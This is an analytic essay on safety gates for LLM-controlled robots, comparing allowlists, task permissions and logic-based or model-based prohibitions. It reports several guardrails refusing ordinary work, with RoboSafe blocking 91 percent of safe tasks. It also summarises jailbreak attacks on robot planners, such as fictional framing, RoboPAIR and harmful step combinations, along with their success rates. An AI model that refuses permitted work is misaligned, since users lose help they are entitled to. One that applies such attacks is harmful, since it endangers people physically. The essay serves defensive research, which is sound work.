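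The watcher detected 61.3 percent of violations that arose during execution, but only 24.8 percent of cases where a person came too close. These figures largely reflect the simulation's settings. The experimenters gave the watcher a fixed chance of detecting a violation for each environment, averaging 60 percent, and it monitored people's distance only under the rules for shared spaces. The results therefore give little idea of how well a watcher would work on a real robot.

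The closest thing to a direct comparison between standing and task permissions comes from office software. Noyan's system grants a permission only if three components agree:

- a fixed list of what the employee's department may do
- a classifier, a small language model trained to predict from the task description which permissions the task needs
- a few rules against dangerous combinations of permissions

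The department's list works like a standing allowlist. Noyan tested the system on 100 invented office tasks with 15 possible permissions. Each permission had a weight from 1 to 3 based on its danger, and the weights added up to 31 points. The department's list removed 27.9 percent of this weight on average, leaving about 22 points. With the classifier added, the system removed 84.4 percent, leaving about 5 points.

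This measure counts every permission removed, including those the task needed, so a system that granted nothing would score 100 percent. The classifier withheld at least one needed permission in 21 percent of tasks. Before the experiment, Noyan decided that a usable system should withhold needed permissions in fewer than 10 percent of tasks, and that on average at least 90 percent of its grants should be correct. No setting met both conditions.

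Part of the problem was that some permissions were too broad. Permission to read a database accounted for a quarter of the classifier's unnecessary grants, and Noyan argues that it covers both harmless and sensitive data. Even a better classifier could not grant access to only the harmless data while one permission covered both. A general "pick up" permission for a robot has the same problem, because it covers both safe and dangerous objects.

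### Turning a request into a permission

A gate enforces a permission as written, even if it was written badly. Chepuri and Srivastava found this in their own tests. They had intended one mission to let the robot return to its base only when its battery was low, but the mission did not include that condition. When the planner proposed returning to base, the gate accepted the action. After they added the condition and replayed the action, the gate rejected it. The non-escalation lemma held throughout, because the original mission did permit the action.

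They could repair the mission because they knew what it should have contained. People who write a standing list have more time to find such errors. In the invented kitchen, reviewers spend ten minutes on each entry, and every complaint improves the list for later tasks. Someone confirming a new mission may spend ten seconds on all of it, and the mission expires before anyone learns much from it.

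Ordinary requests also leave a lot out. "Put the leftovers away" does not specify whether the robot may move a jug that is blocking the shelf, or throw away food that has gone bad. "Tidy the kitchen" names no object. A permission covering everything that might need tidying would be nearly as broad as a standing list. To write a narrow one, the user would have to decide what goes where, which is most of the work they wanted the robot to do.

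The robot can ask before acting, but it has to recognize when it should. SafeGate deferred on only 28.3 percent of the commands that the benchmark classed as ambiguous, and Obi and colleagues accept that this needs more work. The language model GPT-4o, given the same information and told to choose among the three outcomes, deferred on 91.3 percent of the ambiguous commands, but also on 48.2 percent of the safe ones. People would soon tire of a robot that asked a question before nearly half its harmless jobs, and might start approving its requests without reading them.

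Users of terminal agents approve nearly every request they see. AuthGuard-R relies on the operator to notice a wrong destination or an unnecessary permission, but Chepuri and Srivastava did not test whether operators do. The mission compiler's automatic checks cannot replace the operator's review. They can detect that a destination is missing, but they cannot detect that the operator meant a different nurse station.

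Language models can help draft these permissions, and may have to. *SkillScope* (2026), a system that restricts software skills to the actions a task needs, uses a model because fixed rules cannot determine whether an action serves a particular request. But *Secure and Efficient Access Control for Computer-Use Agents via Context Space* (2025) warns that model-generated policies are likely to differ between times and devices, which makes them hard to improve. The same request might allow a household robot to open the oven on Monday but not on Tuesday. Saving and reusing a confirmed permission would avoid this, but as saved permissions accumulate, they become a standing list of task templates.

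Attackers can also target the model that drafts permissions. Noyan acknowledges that the classifier will grant too much if somebody has tampered with the task description. The system in *Contextual Agent Security* guards against this kind of attack by giving the drafting model only trusted information, such as data the user has provided, and withholding anything an attacker could have written, such as incoming email. This works when the user's own words describe the task. If someone tells a robot to follow the note on the refrigerator, the information needed for the permission is in the note, which anyone in the house could have written. A person would then have to read the permission before the robot started.

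*LLM Agent Capabilities Should Follow Task Intent and Context Source* (Zheng, Zhang and Mao, 2026) proposes drafting each permission from four sources: the user's intent, the workflow's instructions, the tool descriptions and the state of the computer. Each source can fill only its own fields. A language model assembles them into a short-lived permission, and a program with fixed rules checks it before any action takes effect. This limits what one corrupted source can change, but it cannot correct a user who asks for the wrong thing.

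Training the planner to use less authority may also help. In *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents*, Tu and Tu (2026) trained a small language model on 1,500 computer tasks, penalising it for using permissions it did not need. On 500 new tasks, the rate of excess-authority errors fell from 4.56 to 0.79 percent, and the share of attempts that succeeded safely rose from 64.36 to 98.48 percent. These results come from one selected training run. Such a planner would less often attempt actions that a narrow permission does not allow. The training required someone to define sufficient permissions for each task in advance, so it does not remove the need to write them.

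A designer can limit the harm from a badly written task permission by keeping a standing list above it. Noyan's department lists do this, and Zheng and colleagues let a task permission narrow the user's existing authority but never widen it. This design gives up one of the two advantages of task permissions. A task permission can still remove access to the medicine cabinet while the robot folds laundry, but it can't add the butter dish for one evening if the standing list leaves it out. In Noyan's test, the department's list removed a permission chosen by the classifier in only two of the 100 tasks, and both tasks needed the permission. Those tasks involved no attacker, however, and the list is mainly meant to limit the harm when someone has misled the classifier.

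## The case for prohibitions combined with judgement

Standing lists and task permissions both stop a robot from doing anything that nobody has approved. Critics of default-deny think this gives up the main reason for having a general-purpose robot. A dishwasher already does one approved job well, but people would buy a household robot for the jobs no manufacturer listed, such as fishing a ring out from behind a radiator or holding a torch while someone changes a fuse. In *How to Raise a Robot*, Hemken, Jacob and colleagues (2023) locate the potential of humanoid robots in their ability to learn "whatever is needed for assistance". They start from this open-ended ability and then add the restrictions that safety, security and privacy require.

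Critics also argue that danger usually depends on circumstances that a list of permitted actions does not describe. Carrying a pan of soup is safe in an empty kitchen but dangerous with a toddler underfoot, although the skill and the object are the same. Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots*, argue that as robots become more capable, what counts as safe depends more on context and becomes harder to define. The first version of the paper gives the example of a building site, which a delivery robot should avoid but a rescue robot may have to enter.

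An allowlist can account for circumstances by adding limits to its entries, as in the refrigerator example, but somebody has to think of those limits. Suppose ten yes-or-no facts matter in the invented kitchen, such as whether a child is present or the floor is wet. Each pair of skill and object can then occur in 1,024 situations, so the kitchen's 2,400 pairs give about 2.5 million combinations, too many for anyone to review one by one. A single rule such as "keep hot liquids away from children" covers many of them, provided something can judge what the rule forbids in the current situation.

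### Turning a "don't" into a check

Yang, Raman and colleagues (2023) argue in *Plug in the Safety Chip* that researchers had put much more work into teaching robots the "dos" than the "don'ts". Their safety chip is software that enforces prohibitions on a language-model planner.

A person writes each constraint in English, and a language model (GPT-4 in the tests) translates it into linear temporal logic, a formal language for statements about the order of events. The same person then checks the formula, which takes some training but is easier than writing one. Software joins the formulas with "and" and converts the result into an automaton, a set of states with rules for moving between them. As the robot works, the automaton tracks whether the robot can still satisfy every constraint.

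In one test, a Spot robot dog had to deliver a book to a bookshelf under ten constraints, including "you have to turn on coffee machine before picking up the book". In ordinary notation the formula is:

¬grabbed(book) W switched_on(coffee machine)

The sign ¬ means "not", and W means "weak until", which requires the left side to stay true until the right side becomes true. If the coffee machine never comes on, the robot is never allowed to pick up the book.

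| Proposed action | Machine on afterwards? | Book in hand afterwards? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| walk to the bedside table | no | no | accepted |
| find the book | no | no | accepted |
| grab the book | no | yes | refused |
| walk to the coffee machine | no | no | accepted |
| touch the coffee machine | yes | no | accepted |
| walk to the bedside table | yes | no | accepted |
| grab the book | yes | yes | accepted |

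After the refusal, a language model, which plays no part in deciding what to refuse, received the constraints, the refused action and the facts that action would have changed. It wrote a short explanation, which the software added to the planner's prompt, and the planner produced the new steps. Yang and colleagues include the explanation because a planner told only that its action was refused will probably propose a similar action.

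The planner then put the book on the shelf and tried to stop, but the chip blocked that too, because another constraint required the robot to put the mail on the office table after shelving the book. Constraints like this one require actions, such as closing the refrigerator after opening it. A list of permitted pairs can't impose such requirements, and a task template can do so only for the sequences it contains.

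The coffee machine rule isn't about danger, and a similar-looking safety rule needs a different formula. If someone writes "don't put the tea towel on the stove until the hotplate is off" with W, the restriction ends the first time the hotplate is off and never returns, even if someone switches it back on. The correct formula is G ¬(towel on stove ∧ hotplate on), where G means "always".

Translation can also introduce errors. Yang and colleagues gave the model sample translations to imitate, and one of them is backwards as printed. The English sentence forbids going to place B before picking up object A, but the formula forbids picking up A before going to B.

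The chip was tested on 20 simulated household tasks, each with one to five constraints. The table shows the results for tasks that involved handling objects.

| Planner | Tasks completed | Runs without a violation |
|---|---|---|
| not told the constraints | 94% | 30% |
| constraints in the prompt | 100% | 56% |
| safety chip, formulas unchecked | 88% | 94% |
| safety chip, formulas checked by experts | 98% | 100% |

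As in the ROSClaw test, the perfect score is nearly guaranteed by definition. Yang and colleagues also assume that the chip always knows the true state of every object, which the simulator supplied. The third row is more informative because it shows that, without the expert check, wrong formulas let some violations through and stopped the robot from finishing some legitimate tasks.

On the real robot, the planner with constraints in its prompt avoided violations in 75 percent of runs with few constraints and in none of the runs with more than five. These runs covered only two tasks, and the planner was a 2023 version of GPT-4, so a current model would probably do better. The chip, which did not depend on the planner to keep track of the constraints, avoided violations in every run while the robot completed 98 percent of its tasks.

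The simulated planner also had a list of eleven allowed skills, including grab, open and switch on. Its prohibitions therefore supplemented a standing allowlist, though that list placed few limits on which objects the robot could use the skills on.

### Applying general rules to the scene

The safety chip requires someone to write every constraint by hand. Ravichandran and colleagues say this makes it and similar methods unsuitable for open-world settings. Their own system, RoboGuard, starts from a few general rules and uses a language model to work out what those rules forbid in the robot's surroundings.

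The designer supplies the rules and a description of the functions the robot can perform. While the robot works, it builds a map of places, objects and people. A trusted model reads the rules, the functions and the map, and writes formulas in temporal logic, with a reason for each. In a simulated office it produced these, among others:

- From the rule against harming people, G ¬goto(ground_21), because a person was standing at that spot.
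- From the same rule, G(goto(doorway_1) → F ¬goto(doorway_1)), where F means "eventually". The robot may enter the doorway but must not stay and block it.
- From the rule about privacy, G ¬inspect(person_1).

Nobody had to list specific doorways or people in advance, and RoboGuard's formulas change with the map. In a test on a real robot, someone told the robot to find a person and collide with them. The map showed no people at first, so RoboGuard let the robot explore. Once a person appeared on the map, the model wrote a formula that kept the robot away from them.

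The trusted model never receives the user's request, so an attacker cannot use it to make the model drop a rule. The attacker has to find a harmful action that the formulas do not prohibit, or corrupt the map. Ravichandran and colleagues acknowledge that a badly wrong map would cause failures.

In the second stage, software turns the planner's proposal into a formula and checks it against the rules with an automaton. Ravichandran and colleagues describe the result as a plan that keeps as much of the user's request as the rules allow, and Huang and colleagues describe it similarly. The algorithm they print, however, returns the plan unchanged if it satisfies all the rules and otherwise returns only the safety rules. If someone asks the robot to check three rooms and one is off limits, the algorithm discards the whole plan instead of having the robot check the other two.

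Ravichandran and colleagues prove that the output satisfies the formulas whatever plan the planner proposes. Like the non-escalation lemma for AuthGuard-R, the proof does not show whether those formulas are the right ones.

### RoboGuard's own tests

Ravichandran and colleagues tested RoboGuard using GPT-4o for both the planner and the trusted model. They gave RoboGuard three rules: respect privacy, do not harm anyone, and stay away from hazardous areas. They chose seven harmful behaviours, including blocking an emergency exit, searching for a weapon and secretly watching someone, and worded each in ten ways. They tried all 70 requests on each of three simulated maps (a small indoor space, a large indoor space and an outdoor area), for a total of 210 trials per attack.

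The simplest attack was a plain request. Another told the planner that it was playing a villain in a film. The strongest was RoboPAIR, in which one language model repeatedly rewrites a harmful request using scores from a second model. Four further versions of RoboPAIR attacked the guarded robot directly, with increasing access to RoboGuard's workings.

| Attack | Success without RoboGuard | Success with RoboGuard |
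|---|---|---|
| plain request | 1.3% | 0.2% |
| film villain | 82.3% | 0.9% |
| RoboPAIR, prepared on the unguarded planner | 92.3% | 2.3% |
| RoboPAIR, given RoboGuard's decisions | – | 2.5% |
| RoboPAIR, also given the map | – | 2.9% |
| RoboPAIR, also given the formulas | – | 3.8% |
| RoboPAIR, given full access | – | 5.2% |

On a real wheeled robot, RoboPAIR succeeded with all 35 harmful requests when RoboGuard was off and with none when it was on. The safety chip's perfect score followed from the definition of a violation, whereas here the trusted model had to recognise the hazards itself, and it recognised most of them.

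The robot also completed all ten safe tasks, both with and without RoboGuard. Ten tasks are too few to show how often RoboGuard would block ordinary requests, and these were easy ones, such as finding a place to sit, counting chairs and checking whether a door was closed. None required the robot to approach a person or handle a tool.

The printed formulas suggest that such tasks would have gone worse. The trusted model forbade the robot to drive to any spot where a person was standing. It also forbade inspecting a hammer or a drill, because these could cause harm. A robot following these formulas could not bring a glass of water to a standing person, or check whether the hammer on the bench was the one its owner had lost. Prohibitions written by a model can therefore make a robot less useful too.

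A further test supports the argument from circumstances more directly. Ravichandran and colleagues dropped the privacy rule for a robot helping after a disaster and told it not to obstruct rescuers, and they dropped the rule about hazardous areas for a robot on a building site. Across the two settings, RoboPAIR succeeded in 97.5 percent of trials without RoboGuard and 2.5 percent with it, and the robot still completed its safe tasks, which now included triaging injured people. Adapting the guard to a different job took only a change of a sentence or two, whereas an allowlist's author would have had to go back through the entries.

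### What rules cost to write and what learning costs in accuracy

Hemken and colleagues compare rules that people write with rules that a model learns. In their example, a robot has to clear a table in a care home resident's room. The table holds dirty dishes that belong to the home, a newspaper the resident paid for, and a diary. Under the policy, the robot must not move private objects.

Hemken and colleagues first wrote the policy as logic. The planning code on their conference poster lets the robot clear an object only if the programmer has labelled it non-personal. The programmer labelled the dishes and the newspaper non-personal and the diary personal. The robot will follow these labels every time, and a person can change one in seconds.

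The code also shows how much a person has to specify. Its goal requires every object on the table to be either labelled non-personal and gone, or labelled personal and still there. If a visitor leaves a pair of glasses and nobody labels them, they meet neither condition, so the planner cannot find a plan and the dishes stay on the table too. Hemken and colleagues doubt that this approach could scale to a real care home, because somebody would have to consider every action, object and policy.

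The logic was also poorly suited to circumstances that change during an action. The planning language treats each action as instantaneous once its preconditions hold. Hemken and colleagues therefore could not directly translate conditions the robot must keep checking as it moves, such as whether the resident is still out of the way.

They then gave the same job to ChatGPT 3.5 and told it not to interact with anything it would consider personal. It needed no labels. It always moved the dishes and never touched the diary, but it moved the newspaper in only some runs. Either choice might be acceptable, but a resident could not rely on getting the same one twice. Hemken and colleagues also cite earlier systems that learned to make access decisions with a precision of about 0.9, so roughly one in ten of the permissions those systems granted was a mistake. They write that learning turns access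 control "from certain enforcement to probable observance".

These are small tests with an old model. A current model would probably recognise personal belongings more reliably, but it might still miss some. Hemken and colleagues propose combining the two approaches, using logical rules for critical policies and learned judgement for the rest. In the care home, a person might write a firm rule about medicine and leave decisions about newspapers to the model.

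### Missed hazards and mistaken approvals

Defenders of default-deny reply that the robot will carry out any dangerous action that the rules or the judging model miss. RoboGuard's trusted model writes only prohibitions and is instructed not to be "too conservative". If it overlooks a hazard, no formula forbids the action, and the second stage, working as designed, approves a harmful plan. Ravichandran and colleagues trace RoboGuard's failures to formulas that the model failed to write. Some of these involved complicated timing. Others depended on the meaning of an object, such as recognising that a hammer can be a weapon as well as a tool.

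How often this happens depends heavily on the judge. In the simulated office building, RoboPAIR succeeded in 4.3 percent of trials when the trusted model reasoned step by step and in 12.8 percent when it wrote the formulas directly. Making the model's output more random as well raised the rate to 25.7 percent. RoboGuard also did much worse on the benchmark by Obi and colleagues than in its own tests.

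A low failure rate also gives limited protection against someone who can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 5.2 percent chance of success, an attacker would have an even chance of succeeding at least once in about 13 attempts. The household would not notice this weakness during ordinary use.

Supporters of prohibitions answer that writing an allowlist takes the same foresight. Someone who approves "pick up the hammer" to let the robot help hang pictures has to identify the hammer as a potential weapon, as RoboGuard's model did. If they don't, the gate will let the robot hand the hammer to an angry person. The care home code requires approval for each object, and its author approved the resident's own newspaper. Whoever writes a standing list also has to judge months in advance, whereas RoboGuard's model can take into account who is in the room.

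This answer is right about circumstances, because an allowlist's author can overlook the toddler in the kitchen as easily as a denylist's author can, and a model that sees the toddler has an advantage over both. The answer is much weaker for objects and actions that nobody considered, because an allowlist's author needs foresight only about the entries they approve.

In the invented kitchen, the allowlist leaves 6 harmful pairs possible and blocks 2,046 harmless ones. A judge that recognised 90 percent of the 60 harmful pairs and wrongly blocked 10 percent of the harmless ones would also leave 6 harmful pairs possible, but would block only 234 harmless ones. It would be as safe as the list and far more useful, and it could assess the 201st object as soon as someone brought it home. But it would have to stay this accurate while someone searched for the hazards it misses, and while circumstances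 changed which pairs were harmful.

The choice between a list and a judge is also separate from the choice of default. RoboGuard could have the trusted model write what the robot may do in the current scene, and refuse everything else. The model would still see the toddler, and the robot would not do something dangerous just because the model had failed to mention the hazard. But the robot would also refuse any harmless action the model forgot to list. Suppose someone asks the robot to water the plants, and the only bottle in reach has no label. If the model overlooks the bottle, a robot limited by prohibitions may pour weedkiller on the plants. With permissions instead, the robot would not use the bottle, so the plants would stay dry even if it held water.

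## Does a closed list stop harm under adversarial prompting?

A working gate blocks every action that isn't on its list, whatever the prompt. If "throw" isn't on the list, an attacker may use a false pretext to get the planner to issue a command to throw a kettle, but the gate will still block it.

An attacker can still misuse what the list permits. They might use a permitted skill on the wrong object, combine permitted steps that are harmful together, or exploit an entry so broad that it covers almost anything.

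### An attack on a robot with 17 skills

In *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) attacked a simulated household robot that had only 17 skills. The tasks came from *SafeAgentBench* (Yin, Pang and colleagues, 2024). They included 300 unsafe tasks, covering ten kinds of risk such as fire, electric shock and poisoning, and 300 safe ones for comparison. The attacker could change the wording of an instruction but not the robot's software or its surroundings.

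The table gives the hazard rate, the share of attack trials that ended in the harmful physical outcome, for two planners with no guardrail.

| Attack | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V3.2 |
|---|---|---|
| places the request in a fictional setting | 55.29% | 44.48% |
| tells the planner to output the steps even if it refuses | 48.12% | 41.47% |
| rewords the request so that it sounds harmless | 32.43% | 28.86% |
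| adds a short string of text tuned on another model (POEX) | 53.20% | 42.47% |
| rewrites the request over ten rounds (RoboPAIR) | 49.66% | 52.24% |
| Average | 47.74% | 41.91% |

Where possible, the simulator checked whether an attack had succeeded by comparing the objects' final state with the harmful state described in the task. For the other tasks, GPT-4o compared the robot's actions with a reference plan.

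The robot's own mistakes probably lowered these figures. With GPT-4o and no guardrail, it completed only 64.77 percent of the safe tasks, which were about as long as the unsafe ones (roughly five steps). If the unsafe tasks were equally difficult, the attacks got the robot to complete nearly three quarters of the unsafe tasks it was capable of completing. A newer planner might refuse more requests, but it would also make fewer mistakes on those it accepted.

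The attacks may not have added much, either. Yin and colleagues had given their unsafe tasks as plain requests to nine planning systems running on GPT-4. The most cautious system refused 10 percent of them, and six of the nine refused none. The robot caused the intended harm in 16 to 60 percent of tasks, depending on the system, as judged by the final state of the objects. The planners and set-ups differ, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but they suggest much of the danger came from what the robot could do with its 17 skills.

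Yin and colleagues chose those skills so that a simulated robot could attempt a wide range of tasks, not as a safety list. The skills include "break", and one of the unsafe tasks is to break a vase. Someone writing an allowlist for a home would be unlikely to include that skill.

A language model wrote the tasks from a list of the objects and actions that the simulator supported, and the researchers kept only the tasks the robot could carry out. Every unsafe task was therefore possible with the 17 skills. Because the test excluded harms that these skills cannot cause, the 47.74 percent figure doesn't measure how much harm a closed list prevents overall. The test shows that a gate that checks only the names of skills does not stop harm that the permitted skills can cause. This finding does not apply to lists whose entries specify objects, places or conditions.

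### What six guardrails added

Wang and colleagues then added six guardrails to the same robot, one at a time. Each checks for signs of danger and lets everything else through. The table shows results for four of them with GPT-4o as the planner. The bypass rate is the share of unsafe trials in which the guardrail never intervened, and a false refusal is a safe instruction that the guardrail blocked.

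| Guardrail | Bypass rate | Hazard rate | False refusals | Safe tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | – | 47.74% | – | 64.77% |
| AgentSpec: fixed rules, checked before each action | 80.47% | 35.55% | 3.36% | 63.76% |
| Llama Guard 3 Vision: a trained classifier, reading the plan | 44.42% | 21.18% | 21.67% | 53.00% |
| EMBGuard: a trained classifier, reading the plan | 38.04% | 19.62% | 31.10% | 45.82% |
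| RoboSafe: conditions written by a language model, checked before each action | 7.24% | 5.75% | 91.00% | 11.33% |

RoboSafe has by far the lowest hazard rate, but mostly because it refuses nearly everything. It cut the hazard rate by 88 percent and the completion of safe tasks by 83 percent. With DeepSeek-V3.2 as the planner, RoboSafe refused less but was also less protective, blocking 74.92 percent of safe instructions with a hazard rate of 15.07 percent.

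Llama Guard did better when it read the user's request before planning began, with a hazard rate of 20.10 percent and a false refusal rate of only 2.68 percent. MADRA, in which several language-model agents debate whether a request is safe, lowered the hazard rate to 13.41 percent with GPT-4o but only to 24.60 percent with DeepSeek-V3.2.

With RoboGuard, which uses a trusted model to turn general rules into formulas for the scene, the hazard rate was 23.85 percent. Against RoboPAIR the rate was 29.35 percent, compared with 2.3 percent in a similar test that Ravichandran and colleagues ran themselves. The two tests used different tasks and surroundings, and a judge that detects hazards well in one set of tasks may miss them in another.

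Both trained classifiers missed more attacks when Wang and colleagues gave them the robot's camera image along with the text, which counts against the argument that a judge has an advantage because it has information about who and what is in the room. EMBGuard's bypass rate on requests rose from 33.07 to 64.07 percent, and Llama Guard's from 40.00 to 54.46 percent. Wang and colleagues suggest that the image mostly shows ordinary household objects, which makes a dangerous request look more innocent. The image also reduced false refusals, presumably for the same reason. A stronger model might use the image better than these two small classifiers, but adding a camera isn't enough to make a judge account for its surroundings.

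The benchmark includes no allowlist narrower than the 17 skills, so it does not show whether a list with object-specific entries would stop more harm than these guardrails or block less useful work than RoboSafe.

### Entries that admit almost anything

Some published lists of robot actions are much broader than the 17 skills. In *Semantic Denial of Service in LLM-Controlled Robots*, Steinberg and Gal (2026) print the interface of a simulated home robot. It lists the 25 functions they say it has, including pick_up, plug_in and water, and then a 26th, do_action(action, target), described as "Any other action". That last function would be a mistake in an allowlist, but Steinberg and Gal wrote the interface for experiments on a different problem.

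If a gate compared only function names with this list, it would accept do_action(throw, kettle). The permitted set *P* would contain every action the planner could put into words, so *P* ∩ *H* would equal *H*, and the list would prevent nothing the robot's controller could carry out. The gate could also check the words in the brackets, but then somebody would have to list the actions do_action may perform, which the line is meant to avoid.

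Less obvious entries have a similar effect. *SafeMind* (2025), a benchmark for household robots, lists about 140 skills. Many are specific, such as "chop", "unplug" and "rinse", but the list also includes "use", "interact" and "adjust". Deleting "cut", "chop" and "slice" would not stop the robot from cutting if "use" still applied to a knife. A reviewer who counted the entries, or checked most of them carefully, could easily miss this.

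Franco and Gershenson (2026), in *Pandora's Toolbox or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, give the problem a mathematical form for software agents. Their argument concerns interpreters, which are programs that run other programs. If *I* is a general interpreter, then for any program *q* and input *x*,

φ*I*(⟨*q*, *x*⟩) = φ*q*(*x*).

Running a general interpreter *I* with a program *q* and an input *x* as its data gives the same result as running *q* directly on *x*. Suppose an allowlist contains *I* but not *q*, which is dangerous. If the agent asks to run *I* with *q* as data, the gate accepts the request because *I* is on the list, and *q* runs although nobody approved it. The gate's log contains only approved requests. An allowlist that includes a general interpreter therefore places no limit on which programs the agent can run.

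Franco and Gershenson prove less about allowlists than their paper's title suggests. They show that a finite denylist always fails to block some version of a dangerous program, because infinitely many programs do the same thing. Their result about allowlists holds only when the list includes a general interpreter. Much of the proof also assumes unlimited running time. When they limit time, memory and the size of values, as any real computer does, one can in principle determine whether an agent is safe, though the calculation may take far too long to be practical.

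The argument doesn't apply to a robot with 12 fixed skills, because its list has no interpreter. It would apply to the software of a robot whose list included "run this script", a tempting entry because language models are good at writing code. The fix is to remove such entries and separately approve the actions people used them for.

### Permitted steps that are harmful together

Naming the object in each entry solves the vase problem, and such lists are a practical size. *LoTa-Bench* (2024), a test of household planners, used 214 action-object pairs in one simulator, close to the 300 in the invented kitchen.

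A list of approved pairs doesn't help when the harm comes from a combination of steps. Huang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbreaking Embodied LLMs via Action-level Manipulation*, found that steps that look harmless individually can together cause physical harm.

With 300 permitted pairs, there are 300⁴ = 8.1 billion possible four-step sequences. Many are impossible or pointless, such as closing the same drawer four times, but someone would have to identify those too. A simulator that tested one sequence per second would take about 257 years to test them all.

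An allowlist might contain "place foil", so that the robot can wrap leftovers, and "switch on microwave", so that it can reheat them. Each entry is reasonable, but together they let the robot put foil in the microwave and switch it on, which can start a fire. Deleting either entry would remove a useful ability, and blocking every dangerous sequence would require a denylist of sequences.

A state condition avoids this by describing the dangerous situation instead of the steps that lead to it. The entry for the microwave might read:

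permit switch_on(*m*) only if, for every object *x* inside *m*, *x* is not metal.

One condition covers every sequence that ends with metal in a running microwave, no matter how many steps earlier the foil went in or whether the robot or a person put it there.

Before it allows the robot to start a microwave, the gate has to account for everything inside. *CAPSafe* (Farag, Stoyanchev and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a metal spoon lying in a bowl. The bowl is safe to heat but the spoon is not, so a gate that checked only the bowl, as the object the robot had placed inside, would allow the heating. The gate also needs information about what each object is made of and whether anyone has opened the door since the robot last looked inside.

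The condition has another weakness, which has nothing to do with sensors. "Not metal" is a small denylist inside an allowlist. One of the hazardous tasks that Yin and colleagues published is to put eggs in the microwave and switch it on. Eggs contain no metal, so the gate would accept, and the eggs could explode. A safer entry applies default-deny to the contents as well:

permit switch_on(*m*) only if the robot has looked inside *m* since the door last opened and, for every object *x* inside *m*, *x* is on the list of things approved for heating.

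With this version, the robot refuses eggs and anything it can't identify, even if nobody thought of them in advance. It also refuses a new lunchbox until somebody approves it.

### How many conditions a kitchen needs

A few dozen conditions can replace a very long list of cases. Farag and colleagues identified 41 causes of household hazards and defined each by an action, the kinds of object involved, and the properties that make the action dangerous. For example, wiping a stove burner is dangerous while the burner is hot. When they applied the 41 causes to 181 simulated environments, their software generated 732,370 combinations of an action and a situation, some safe and some not.

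The 41 causes are only the ones that Farag and colleagues thought of. *EMBGuard* (2026), which introduced one of the classifiers above, gives the example of cleaning a kitchen sink with an electric blender left in it. Wiping a sink is normally harmless, so a reviewer could easily approve it without picturing a blender there. A positive condition is again safer, because an entry that permits wiping only when the sink is empty would rule out wiping around the blender and around hazards nobody listed, such as a carving knife.

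Farag and colleagues found that planners make such judgements unreliably, although leaving the judgements to them would be simpler. In a test with no attacker, they gave nine language models 243 household tasks in scenes with an average of 96 objects and 12 possible hazards. The models received a complete and correct written description of each scene, so they didn't have to interpret camera images. The best model, Gemini 3 Pro, completed 78.19 percent of the tasks safely, and the others stayed below 65 percent.

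Judging single actions was easier, though it again involved a trade-off. Gemini 3 Pro recognised 99.2 percent of the unsafe actions but classed 22.7 percent of the safe ones as unsafe. Qwen3-32B had the highest overall accuracy, 92.6 percent, but missed 8.2 percent of the unsafe actions.

A gate that applied the 41 conditions to the same scene descriptions would make no errors on this test, because the conditions define which actions count as hazardous. That result would not show how the gate handles hazards outside the 41, and no robot in a real kitchen receives a complete and correct description. But once somebody has written a condition and the robot knows the relevant facts, a simple program can apply it faster and more reliably than a language model can. In the tests by Wang and colleagues, AgentSpec's fixed rules took practically no time, while RoboSafe's model took about 23 seconds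 per task to run its checks.

Refusing to run a microwave with foil inside doesn't remove the foil. *SafetyALFRED* (2026), another test of household planners, pairs each of its six hazards with a corrective action that the robot must keep taking until the hazard is gone. An allowlist could do the same. The gate that Chepuri and Srivastava built already returns a reason with each refusal, such as an object outside the mission's scope. A planner could use that reason to choose a remedy, but the remedy must also be on the list. If the robot may place foil but not take it out of the microwave, it will refuse to reheat anything until a person removes the foil.

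### Approving whole tasks

Task templates limit combinations by fixing the order of the steps. Suppose a manufacturer approves 50 templates, each with three blanks and ten permitted choices for each blank. The templates allow 50,000 different jobs instead of billions of sequences. Testing every job for ten minutes would still take more than 8,000 hours, but a reviewer only has to check whether each of 1,500 choices is safe in its blank. Chepuri and Srivastava allow similar choices in a signed mission, which can name several acceptable containers. The planner may pick one of them but not add another.

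If the gate lets the robot work on only one template at a time, an attacker cannot add steps to that template but can still choose which template to run and what goes into its blanks. In a template for watering plants, a blank for the liquid would need the same care as the microwave's contents.

Templates are weakest where one job ends and another begins. *Building Trustworthy Household Robots through Open-World Safety* (2026) notes that finishing, cancelling or switching a task does not undo what the robot has already done. The robot might leave a foil-covered dish in the microwave during one approved job and switch the microwave on during a later one. A permission that expires with its task has the same weakness, because it limits combinations of actions within the task but the foil is still there after the permission expires.

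A template can reduce this risk by requiring the robot to leave things in a safe state. In the scenes that Farag and colleagues built, about 7 of the 12 hazards concerned what the robot left behind, such as an open refrigerator or a burner left on. But a template can't control what people put in a microwave, so a template for reheating still needs a condition on the microwave's contents at the start. Templates can replace many of the conditions on the order of steps, but not those on the state of the room.

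### Keeping a memory of the scene

Conditions like these require the robot to remember what it has done. *PROTEA* (Altaweel, Al Nahian et al., 2026) describes a plan in which a robot pours bleach into a cup, moves the cup to a table and later uses it to serve coffee, with unrelated chores between these steps. A gate that examined only the last step would miss the bleach, because that step only involves pouring coffee into a cup.

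PROTEA is a language-model judge with a memory. It checks a plan as follows:

1. It removes from the scene description every object that the plan doesn't use.
2. It gives the judge the next action, the current state of the remaining objects and the actions so far. The judge decides whether the action is malicious.
3. If the judge objects, the robot stops. Otherwise a second call to the language model works out how the action changes the scene, and PROTEA stores the new state for the next check.

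By the time the robot reaches for the coffee, the memory should contain a cup with bleach in it.

Altaweel and colleagues tested PROTEA on ordinary household plans with harmful behaviour added, such as putting a metal fork in a microwave and switching it on. The harmful steps were consecutive in the easiest cases and separated by at least five harmless steps in the hardest. For comparison, the same models judged each plan in one go, with the full scene description and no memory.

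Without PROTEA, the models caught between 50.7 percent (Phi-4) and 95.5 percent (Grok-3-mini) of harmful plans, a measure called recall. PROTEA substantially improved recall for the three weakest models, even in the hardest cases. It made the three strongest models worse overall, mainly by lowering their precision, the share of flagged plans that were harmful.

| Judge | Precision, whole plan at once | Precision, PROTEA | Recall, whole plan at once | Recall, PROTEA |
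|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 90.2% | 80.7% | 94.0% | 92.4% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 96.3% | 75.4% | 85.5% | 85.6% |
| Grok-3-mini | 92.9% | 68.9% | 95.5% | 94.6% |

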